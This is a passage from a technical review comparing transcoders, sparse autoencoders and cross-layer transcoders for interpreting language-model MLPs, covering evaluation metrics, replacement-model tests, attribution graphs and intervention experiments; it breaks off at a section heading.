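They also rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They based each rating on the texts that most activated the feature, without knowing which dictionary it came from.

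| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but fires on a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 because the samples are small. The last row, a subset of the first, shows a larger difference: 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features only detected a particular token, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. This may have more to do with the SAE's location than with its objective. The group used an SAE trained on the MLP's input for the ratings, because a transcoder's encoder also reads that input, but used different SAEs, trained on the MLP's output, for the loss comparison.

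### The "greater-than" circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues were mainly interested in tracing computations, so they wanted to show that transcoders are no less accurate or readable than sparse autoencoders. Their largest example is a task that Hanna and colleagues had already studied in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task.

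The group ran the prompt with all 100 two-digit years and selected the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most. The top three each activated on years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that follow. An SAE on the layer's output could have shown which years a feature promotes. To learn which years activate it, the group traced the transcoder's encoder directions back, through an attention head in layer 9, to features in the first MLP. Two-digit numbers were among the tokens with the strongest effect on those early features, though they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

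They then zeroed all but the top few features in the layer and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not recover the original model's performance, so the account of the circuit is short but incomplete. The experiment did not include an SAE, so it can't show how much worse an SAE-based analysis would have been.

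The researchers also tried to work out what a feature does without seeing any of the text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, they traced its activation to a semicolon at the current token and to a surname, a year and an opening parenthesis earlier in the text. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts that activate it. Tracing can predict how a transcoder feature behaves, which is a harder test than finding a pattern in texts already read. This result doesn't show that GPT-2's own layer has a matching part.

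### Automated scores and the skip path

Nobody can rate tens of thousands of features by hand, so most later comparisons use a language model to rate them. *Sparse Transformer* describes a typical version applied to neurons. GPT-4o-mini reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of them. Using only the description, it then sorts 20 new texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. The score is the fraction it sorts correctly, and guessing gives 0.5 because half of the texts activate the neuron. If the description is "loud noises" and the model correctly sorts nine of the ten texts that activate the neuron and eight of the ten that don't, the score is 0.85.

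Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same data, with dictionaries of 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 features, and compared them using automated scores. Transcoder features scored higher on average than SAE features. On Pythia-160M, however, ordinary transcoders added more loss than SAEs did, unlike in the 2024 comparison.

The skip path reversed this. At all three dictionary sizes, skip transcoders had the lowest added loss and a higher average score than SAEs. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also describes the skip path as fixing transcoders' sometimes weaker reconstruction without lowering the scores. Part of the gain comes from extra parameters, though. The scores cover only the features, so the skip matrix could be computing much of the layer's output without affecting them.

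### Has the ranking held?

In 2024, Google DeepMind released SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs on the MLP's output across six layers. Shi and colleagues treat this result as an open disagreement with Dunefsky and colleagues.

The developers suggested several possible reasons. Transcoders might work less well on larger models, or on gated MLPs, a newer design in which each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the input. JumpReLU, which keeps activations above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero, might help SAEs more than transcoders. One of the implementations might also contain a mistake.

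Gated MLPs can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M has ordinary MLPs and plain transcoders did worse than SAEs there too. The activation function seems a better candidate. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU with a penalty that shrinks activations, while the two comparisons that favoured SAEs used TopK or JumpReLU, which avoid the shrinkage. If shrinkage hurts SAEs more than transcoders, the early advantage of transcoders was partly an artefact of how people trained dictionaries at the time.

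A comparison on an image generator fits this pattern. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures at three depths of FLUX.1[schnell], which has separate MLPs for image and text. Both again used ReLU and a shrinking penalty. In all six settings, the transcoders' error at a given L0 was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower.

*Sparse Transformer* compared a TopK SAE with a TopK transcoder in its main experiment, and the transcoder did clearly better. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active on a token, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features. For every neuron, they found the feature whose decoder direction was closest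 to the vector that the neuron writes, then averaged the cosine similarities over all neurons. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Type of sparsity | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
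| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

(BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens. Matryoshka dictionaries contain smaller dictionaries, each of which must also reconstruct the target.)

This result is surprising because the task seems to suit the SAE. The output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed list, and the SAE receives that output as its input. Lower error alone doesn't explain the transcoder's advantage. The Matryoshka transcoder and the SAE with eight active features have nearly the same error, about 0.036, but the transcoder's similarity is 0.559 and the SAE's is 0.464. The researchers' explanation is that an SAE can learn any vectors that make reconstruction easier, whereas a transcoder needs vectors whose activations it can predict from the layer's input.

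The transcoder had an advantage it would lack in an ordinary model, because the layer is itself built like a transcoder. It was also less accurate about what activates the neurons. With eight active features, the similarity between its encoder directions and the neurons' input directions was only 0.564, compared with about 0.24 for the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space. An account of the mechanism depends heavily on what activates the neurons, so the figure of 0.709 somewhat overstates the transcoder's performance.

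In *Gemma Scope 2*, the newest large release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They found that skip paths lowered the transcoders' FVU at a given L0, but they did not rank transcoders against SAEs. Other groups can now make that comparison because the release includes both kinds with 16,000 and 256,000 features at matching sparsity targets. Suitable pairs were scarce before then. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B.

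Based on current evidence, I expect a skip transcoder to roughly match an SAE trained on the same MLP's output. The evidence for plain transcoders is mixed.

### Different targets

An SAE's error is harder to compare with a transcoder's when the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, because their FVUs are then fractions of different variances. Suppose the stream's variance is 20 times that of one MLP's output. If an SAE leaves 10% of the stream's variance unexplained, its error has twice the variance of the MLP's output, while the error of a transcoder with the same FVU has a tenth of that output's variance. McDougall and colleagues found a related problem among SAEs alone. FVU was roughly comparable at different locations in the model, but SAEs on the residual stream consistently added more loss than those on MLP or attention outputs.

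When the SAE reconstructs the MLP's output, as in the FLUX experiment, both methods have the same target and their errors are directly comparable. The tasks still differ, because the SAE also receives the MLP's output as its input. Without a limit on sparsity, it could copy that input, while a transcoder would still have to compute the output from the MLP's input.

The effect on the model's output is the only measure that applies wherever the SAE is placed, but it also involves two different substitutions. An SAE re-encodes the output of the original MLP, which still runs, while a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation. In the AND-gate example, the SAE was right on every input only because the original neuron had already computed the AND. An SAE's low added loss is therefore not evidence that anyone understands how the layer works.

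A transcoder that ties with an SAE on added loss has therefore done the harder job, and one that does slightly worse may still be more useful for tracing. But low added loss is only weak evidence that the transcoder's mechanism is right.

The measure can also be so easy that both methods score almost perfectly. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) trained transcoders on the MLPs and SAEs on the residual stream of a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The original model's accuracy was 99.62%, and it stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% with either kind of dictionary. Differences this small are weak evidence about which dictionary is better.

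### What an interpretability score leaves out

A feature's score depends partly on its description. A clear feature scores badly if the language model describes it badly, a problem that *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tries to avoid by not using descriptions. A vague description can also score too well. Suppose a feature fires only on "bread" and the description is "food". If the texts where the feature doesn't fire are chosen at random, few of them will mention food, so "food" will score nearly as well as "bread".

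How often features fire can also affect the comparison, because McDougall and colleagues found that rarer features tend to be somewhat easier to interpret. Matching dictionary size and L0 gives an SAE and a transcoder the same average firing rate, but one could still have a few very common features and many rare ones. Its average interpretability score could then be higher for that reason alone.

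The bigger limitation is that these scores measure only whether someone can describe when a feature fires, not whether the network uses it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Most of the SAE features it examined were one or the other, and only a few were both. A high interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to a feature's effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds a similar problem in transcoders, where many interpretable features do not match the MLP's Jacobian. Transcoders' higher scores suggest that their features are easier to interpret, but they are not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

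### When an SAE is the better choice

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page recommends SAEs for inspecting what a layer represents and transcoders for following computations over several steps. This seems right. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model represents the fact that someone is testing it. Attention may have brought that information to the current token, and training encourages a transcoder to learn a feature for it only if the feature helps to predict an MLP's output. An SAE on the residual stream can capture the information regardless of which part of the model it came from. The SAE can't explain how the model reached its conclusion, but the team doesn't need that explanation for this purpose.

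*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes two ways to find such features. Researchers can compare each feature's average activation on texts with and without some property and take the features that differ most. Or they can generate descriptions for all the features and search the descriptions. The first method works only if they already know what they are looking for. In one example, ranking features by activation brought up a strongly active feature for Chinese-language text.

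An SAE may be unnecessary if a team already has labelled examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* cites tests by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did not outperform logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. SAEs make the most sense when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

SAEs can also be useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's activation. SAE features had been relatively ineffective on an earlier benchmark, AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* argues that the problem was partly the choice of features. Keeping only features with a clear effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores. At one layer, the SAE features then did best among methods that edit the model's activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best method's performance. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues,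 SAEs did better than transcoders at removing knowledge or concepts from a model.

Tracing can still help choose features. Image models often make a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies a white one. To correct such errors, Mazur and colleagues suppressed a "red" transcoder feature and three others. They chose the other three either by tracing or because they tended to be active at the same time as the first. The second method could also be used with an SAE, since it needs only activations. Tracing produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images and co-activation in 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But tracing ruined the object in only 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for co-activation.

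## Running the replacement model in place of the original

Most of the comparisons so far put one substitute into a model and left the other layers unchanged. A harder test is to replace every MLP at once, run the resulting model, and measure how closely its output matches the original's.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that this test matters because a replacement model should be able to explain the original's behaviour by itself. Part of the early case for transcoders was also that they preserved the model's output better than SAEs on MLP outputs did, with lower KL divergence at a similar FVU.

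### How errors compound

Suppose the first layer of a model writes 10 to the residual stream, the second layer reads this and writes the same amount again, and the output depends on the total, 20. The first layer's substitute writes only 9, while the second layer's substitute is a perfect copy of its layer. If the second substitute reads the original model's stream, it writes 10, and the total is 19. If it reads the stream produced by the replacement model, it writes 9, and the total is 18, because the second substitute repeats the first one's error.

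Real substitutes also receive unfamiliar inputs. Researchers normally train transcoders on activations from the original model, but in a running replacement model every substitute after the first reads a stream that contains earlier errors. With JumpReLU, a small error can remove a feature's whole contribution, as when a feature with a threshold of 5 receives 4.9 instead of 5.2. The attention layers also read the altered stream, so an error can change which tokens they copy information from. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error at any point can severely degrade the result.

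*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) measured how replacing MLPs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) affected the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image network cuts a picture into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a summary token for the whole picture. The researchers trained CLTs on the original model's activations, then fed each replacement's output into the next layer. When they replaced all 12 MLPs only at the summary token, accuracy on a 100-category task stayed between 61.3% and 61.7%, compared with 61.65% for the original. When they replaced the MLPs at the patch tokens, accuracy fell to 51.1% with one type of sparsity. When only the summary token's MLPs were replaced, that token could still collect information from patches that the original MLPs had processed.

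Compounding isn't always this damaging. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs of their image generator without correcting for errors. The generator makes each picture in four passes, so errors could build up over 16 layers and four passes. The transcoders for image tokens had normalised errors of 0.04 to 0.30, yet on 512 prompts the replacement model produced images that the researchers describe as qualitatively the same as the original's. This is a looser standard than predicting the same token, since a picture can change in many small ways and still look the same.

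### The 18-layer result

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLPs in their 18-layer language model (the first layer has none) with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They left attention running as usual and did not correct for the CLT's errors. The prompts were short texts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement and original models chose the same top token on 50% of the prompts.

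Leaving out confident predictions lowers this figure, since those are the easiest to reproduce, but leaving out the original's mistakes probably raises it. Because the original is right on every prompt in the set, any model that gives the right answer agrees with it. An unrelated language model of similar ability would therefore agree on many of these prompts without sharing any of the original's mechanisms.

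The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the 50% itself. Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number. CLTs also beat a baseline that used the model's own neurons and set every activation below some threshold to zero. (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later found neurons ahead of transcoders on KL divergence.)

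A CLT has far more decoder weights than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, with equal training compute, CLTs are better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equal on others.

CLTs may also have an advantage because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a late one. This leaves fewer substitutes between the input and the output, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this explanation for a related result. But these direct routes also let a CLT skip the original's intermediate steps, as in the example with $u$ and $v$. A higher agreement rate for CLTs is therefore poor evidence that their mechanisms are closer to the original's.

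*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives the 50% figure as the agreement rate for full CLT replacement, though it describes the prompts only as coming from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

### A 98.7% match

Some later figures look much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the top token for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model. The paper studies software that lets a language model keep facts between conversations by writing them to memory, deciding how to update them, and reading them back. The substitutes were per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each, the same set that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used to study planning.

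The test used 50 prompts for each of the three operations, and the models agreed on 148 of the 150 prompts (98.7%). On each prompt, Mao and colleagues compared the predictions at a single position, just after a fixed piece of formatting that tells the model what kind of answer to give. For the update decision, the instructions allow only four answers: add, update, delete or none. Matching predictions in this setting is much easier than matching them on uncertain words in varied text.

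It also matters whether the replacement model contained error terms, which researchers add to make it match the original exactly on a single prompt. This corrected version, called a local replacement model, uses frozen attention and adds the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. Shi and colleagues point out that the match therefore includes whatever computation the features failed to capture. If a transcoder predicted 0 for everything, the error terms would contain the MLP's entire output.

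Mao and colleagues include error terms when they trace circuits, but they don't specify whether they kept them in the agreement test. The KL divergence was only 0.0004, which would be remarkable if transcoders alone had replaced all 28 MLPs. The larger Qwen models had similar results, and the sparser transcoders matched the original at least as well as the less sparse ones, although sparser dictionaries usually have larger errors. These results would be easier to explain if the error terms were present and the few disagreements came from rounding, but easy prompts might also explain them.

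Mao and colleagues found no circuits for writing or reading memories in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% figure as proof that poor transcoders weren't the reason. The argument works only if they ran the test without error terms.

| Test | Substitutes | Error terms | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | CLT for all MLPs | None | Varied text; original correct but under 80% confident | Same top token on 50% |
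| Mao and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B | Per-layer transcoders for all MLPs | Not specified | 150 memory prompts, one position each | Same top token on 98.7% |
| *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, CLIP | CLT for all MLPs, all tokens | None | Images from 100 ImageNet categories | Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 70.8% |
| Mazur and colleagues, FLUX.1[schnell] | Per-layer transcoders for all MLPs | None | 512 image prompts | Qualitatively the same images |

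The first two rows differ in the model, the substitutes and the prompts, and possibly in whether anything was missing from the replacement model, so they don't show that transcoders improved from 50% to 98.7% in a year.

### Training on the output

Reducing reconstruction error is only an indirect way to match the original model's outputs. One high-variance direction took up 593 of an ordinary SAE's features. When Braun and colleagues replaced the values along that direction, the KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions.

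A small part of an activation's variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split vectors that represent concepts inside a language model into two parts. The part built from directions that strongly affect the model's output held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Training an SAE on squared error would put much more weight on reconstructing the remainder, since it holds most of the variance.

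Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs train on the final output instead. They compared three kinds at the middle of GPT-2 small, each with room for 46,080 features, and picked examples with similar added loss:

| SAE | L0 | Features in use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with the penalty on later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

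At equal L0, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the ordinary SAE. They took two to three and a half times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably reduce the gap in loss. The version with the penalty scored at least as well as the ordinary SAE on automated interpretability, and it had only two features near the high-variance direction.

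In the version without the penalty, reconstructed activations after the first token were on average only 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. The output could still be accurate because GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer uses it, and training on the output alone did not push the SAE to match the original lengths. The shortening is worrying because length determines how much the stream counts relative to what later layers add.

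Two SAEs trained only on the output also learned quite different features when they started from different random points. Two ordinary SAEs learned similar features under the same test, as did two trained with the penalty. Braun and colleagues infer that many different sets of features can produce the same output while affecting later layers differently.

They also considered the objection that a measure stops being useful once people train for it. They answered that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This argument is reasonable for a single SAE, whose output must still pass through the original network's remaining layers. It is less convincing when every MLP is replaced and all the replacements train together.

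### Switching the inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues, at Goodfire, tested this case on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained transcoders for all four MLPs together on the KL divergence of the final output. Each transcoder's encoder read the original model's clean stream in one set of runs and the replacement model's error-carrying stream in the other. The transcoders averaged 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer.

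The researchers then evaluated each set under both conditions. A transcoder that had learned to copy its MLP should do well on clean inputs and only somewhat worse on slightly inaccurate ones. The added loss for per-layer transcoders was:

| Trained on | Run on clean inputs | Run on error-carrying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-carrying inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

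CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, which decomposes the weights, stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in all conditions.

The original model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token. An added loss of 0.18 lowers this to 1 in 18, while an added loss of 2.9 to 3.5 lowers it to between 1 in 270 and 1 in 500, so in the latter case the replacement model has lost most of its ability to predict text.

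Even the good results look worse when the added loss is compared with the original model's progress during training. By Bushnaq and colleagues' figures, adding 0.18 raises the loss to what it was after between 12% and 27% of the original model's training, and adding 0.32 raises it to what it was after about 8%.

They attribute the failures to transcoders learning to compensate for one another's errors. In the example with a total of 20, suppose the first substitute still writes 9, and the second is trained on inputs that contain this error. The second can learn to write 11 whenever it reads 9, which makes the total exactly 20. If it then reads the clean value, 10, it writes about 12.2, and the total is 21.2. A perfect copy of the second layer would write 10, for a total of 19. Joint training on the output rewards the compensating substitute, although it is the worse copy.

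Each set of transcoders failed on inputs it hadn't trained on, but unfamiliarity isn't a sufficient explanation. The transcoders trained on error-carrying inputs failed on the original model's own activations, where a copy of the MLP should work best. They may have been correcting errors, or they may have developed their own way of passing information to one another, perhaps at a different scale, as the shortened activations in GPT-2 small would suggest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but either way, the individual transcoders don't do the jobs of the MLPs they replace.

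Bushnaq and colleagues also trained each per-layer transcoder separately, on the final output of a model whose other layers were all original. These transcoders added 0.13 to 0.19 of loss on average when inserted one at a time, and 0.56 to 0.99 when inserted together. Four losses of 0.13 to 0.19 would sum to 0.52 to 0.76, so most of the total seems to come from the individual errors, and compounding adds a modest amount. These transcoders also received inputs that they hadn't been trained on, yet they did far better than the jointly trained ones under switched conditions. This makes compensation the more plausible explanation for the large failures.

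Training on the network's output also made features less consistent between training runs, as in Braun and colleagues' experiment. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each feature with its closest counterpart from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.44 for per-layer transcoders trained on the network's output and 0.81 for those trained to reconstruct their own layer's output. For CLTs, the figures were 0.35 and 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

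The switching test covered only transcoders trained on the final output, so none of this shows that ordinary transcoders compensate for one another. An ordinary per-layer transcoder is trained separately, so its training never includes the errors it would have to correct. The case of ordinary CLTs is less clear, because features from several layers jointly predict each MLP's output and can make up for one another's errors there.

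### What a close match can establish

Bushnaq and colleagues call accurate reproduction of the model's behaviour "necessary (though not sufficient)" for mechanistic faithfulness. If a replacement model fails without error terms, its features have missed something important or added something false. However, a failure of the whole replacement model doesn't show that every step it found is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT chose a different token from the original model on half of the prompts, but most of the steps it found on those prompts may still have been right, because one missing feature can change the answer.

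A close match is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how the substitutes were trained. Per-layer transcoders trained only to imitate their own MLPs are not directly trained to produce the right final prediction. If they produce it when run together, the most likely reason is that each is a fairly good copy of its MLP. Transcoders trained together on the final output would match it whether or not they were good copies. A replacement model with a higher KL divergence may therefore be more faithful than one with a lower divergence, and researchers who choose between training methods by output match alone risk selecting transcoders that compensate for each other's errors.

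Switching the inputs is an easy way to detect compensation, but it doesn't detect every wrong mechanism. The false AND gate, which ignores $x_2$, would pass under both conditions as long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ always occurred together and earlier errors affected them equally. Detecting it requires changing $x_1$ but not $x_2$ in both models and comparing the results.

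## Attribution graphs and tests by intervention

Researchers usually run tests like this on one prompt at a time and take their predictions from an attribution graph. The graph shows how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output on that prompt. Since the graph describes a modified replacement model, researchers still have to check its predictions in the original model.

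### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. They then build a local replacement model that uses the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of the MLPs.

The local replacement model keeps attention weights and normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, at their recorded values. In the original model, changing one feature could change where an attention head attends or rescale the whole stream, so the feature's effect on later features would depend on everything else in the stream. With both frozen, the path from one feature's decoder to another's encoder is linear, so if a feature writes twice as much, the later feature receives twice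 as much from it.

The researchers then correct the CLT's output at each layer and token by adding a constant error term, so every activation in the stream equals the original model's.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the strength

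$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two. This is the transcoder factorisation from earlier, with the route through the stream and those through attention heads combined into one weight, which holds only for this prompt. With a CLT, $w_{s \to t}$ includes everything the source writes at any layer before the target reads the stream.

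The edges into a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total input before the threshold. In the graph for the acronym, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying each word's first letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG".

### Why the match is exact

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the error terms guarantee this match only on the prompt the researchers computed them for.

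Such a match proves little, as the wrong AND gate from earlier shows. Its transcoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$ and ignores $x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the layer and the transcoder both output 1, so the error term is zero. The graph has an edge of 2 from $x_1$ and none from $x_2$. When only $x_1$ is 1, the transcoder wrongly outputs 1, but an error term of −1 corrects it. The outputs therefore match on every input, even though the graph is wrong about which inputs the layer responds to.

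*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, which scientists study in place of the organism they want to understand. On this view, an attribution graph explains the replacement model, and it explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then $M^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $M^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

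$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Influence is computed from absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer counts as much as one that strongly promotes it.

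A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. For example, three separate features respond to "Digital" in the acronym prompt. The researchers also looked for a feature active on all of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found none. They therefore group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", and most published diagrams show these groups. Automatic clustering didn't work well enough for them, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering method to reduce the manual work.

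### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features rather than unexplained error. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens.

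For example, an output might get 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, while the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error term. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is the average of 0.8 and 0.5 with weights of 1 and 0.8, or about 0.67. Completeness gives partial credit for each step, whereas one large error near the start of a path removes most of that path's contribution to the replacement score.

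Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The paper on *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, reports approximate scores for two small open models (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
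| 18-layer model, one prompt | Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The scores are more useful for comparing methods within one study than across studies, because the models and prompts differ. The open CLTs in the last row also leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, about twice as much as the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, so their scores don't show that they are better.

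In the first two rows, the completeness scores are nearly equal, but the CLT's replacement score is much higher. Shorter paths could explain most of this difference. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If every step loses the same share to error, the replacement score should be roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the path length. That gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. So the CLT may explain each step about as well as the per-layer transcoders but have fewer steps. Having fewer steps makes the graph easier to read, but it is poor evidence of faithfulness if the original model takes the longer path.

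The joint report from five organisations found the same ranking on GPT-2, where CLTs beat per-layer transcoders even with a similar number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues also found that skip paths lowered reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. The skip matrix passes on errors from earlier layers too, and the influence of those errors doesn't raise the score. In the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, the replacement score of their skip transcoders fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, while the KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20.

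Small differences in reconstruction error can also be misleading. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the scores to graphs built from SAE features, and an SAE with an error of 0.167 did better on both scores than one with an error of 0.162. Draye and colleagues found that training directly on the replacement score gave unstable and noisy results.

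Neither score tests the mechanism. The wrong AND gate has no error when its two inputs are on, so it scores a perfect 1 on both. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* classifies the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, separate from tests that run the whole replacement model in place of the original.

### Changing a feature in the original model

Researchers test a graph by intervening on the original model as if a feature's activation had changed, then checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The feature exists only in the transcoder, so they make the change through the original model's MLP outputs. They calculate what the feature would contribute at its new activation, adjust the MLP outputs to match, and run the rest of the model. They then apply the transcoder's encoders to the resulting residual stream to measure the later features'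 activations.

A CLT feature complicates this because it writes to several layers. In the original model, layer 3's output may partly result from layer 2's, so adding the feature's contribution to both layers as they run could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and fixing them at those values, so only the layers after the range can respond.

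With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, even if the graph is wrong. Suppose a later layer of the AND-gate network writes "yes" whenever the gate is on. Both inputs start at 1, and we set $x_2$ to 0 in the original network. The wrong transcoder's gate feature stays at 1, as its graph predicts, because its encoder ignores $x_2$. But the original MLP now writes 0, so "yes" disappears. The graph's first step passed the test despite being wrong, and the error showed up only in the next step. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard these knock-on effects as the real test.

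In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most weight to changes in the original model's output. This partly answers the worry that a graph explains only the replacement model, because the features come from the transcoder but the response comes from the original model.

The changes are often large. Researchers commonly set a feature to the negative of its original activation, or a multiple of that, because setting it to zero has too little effect. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature hardly affected the answer, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times its original value to see an effect. They suspect that each feature captures only part of the mechanism. A response to such a large change is evidence that the connection exists and has the predicted sign, but it is a poor measure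 of the connection's strength on the original prompt.

### Adding 36 and 59

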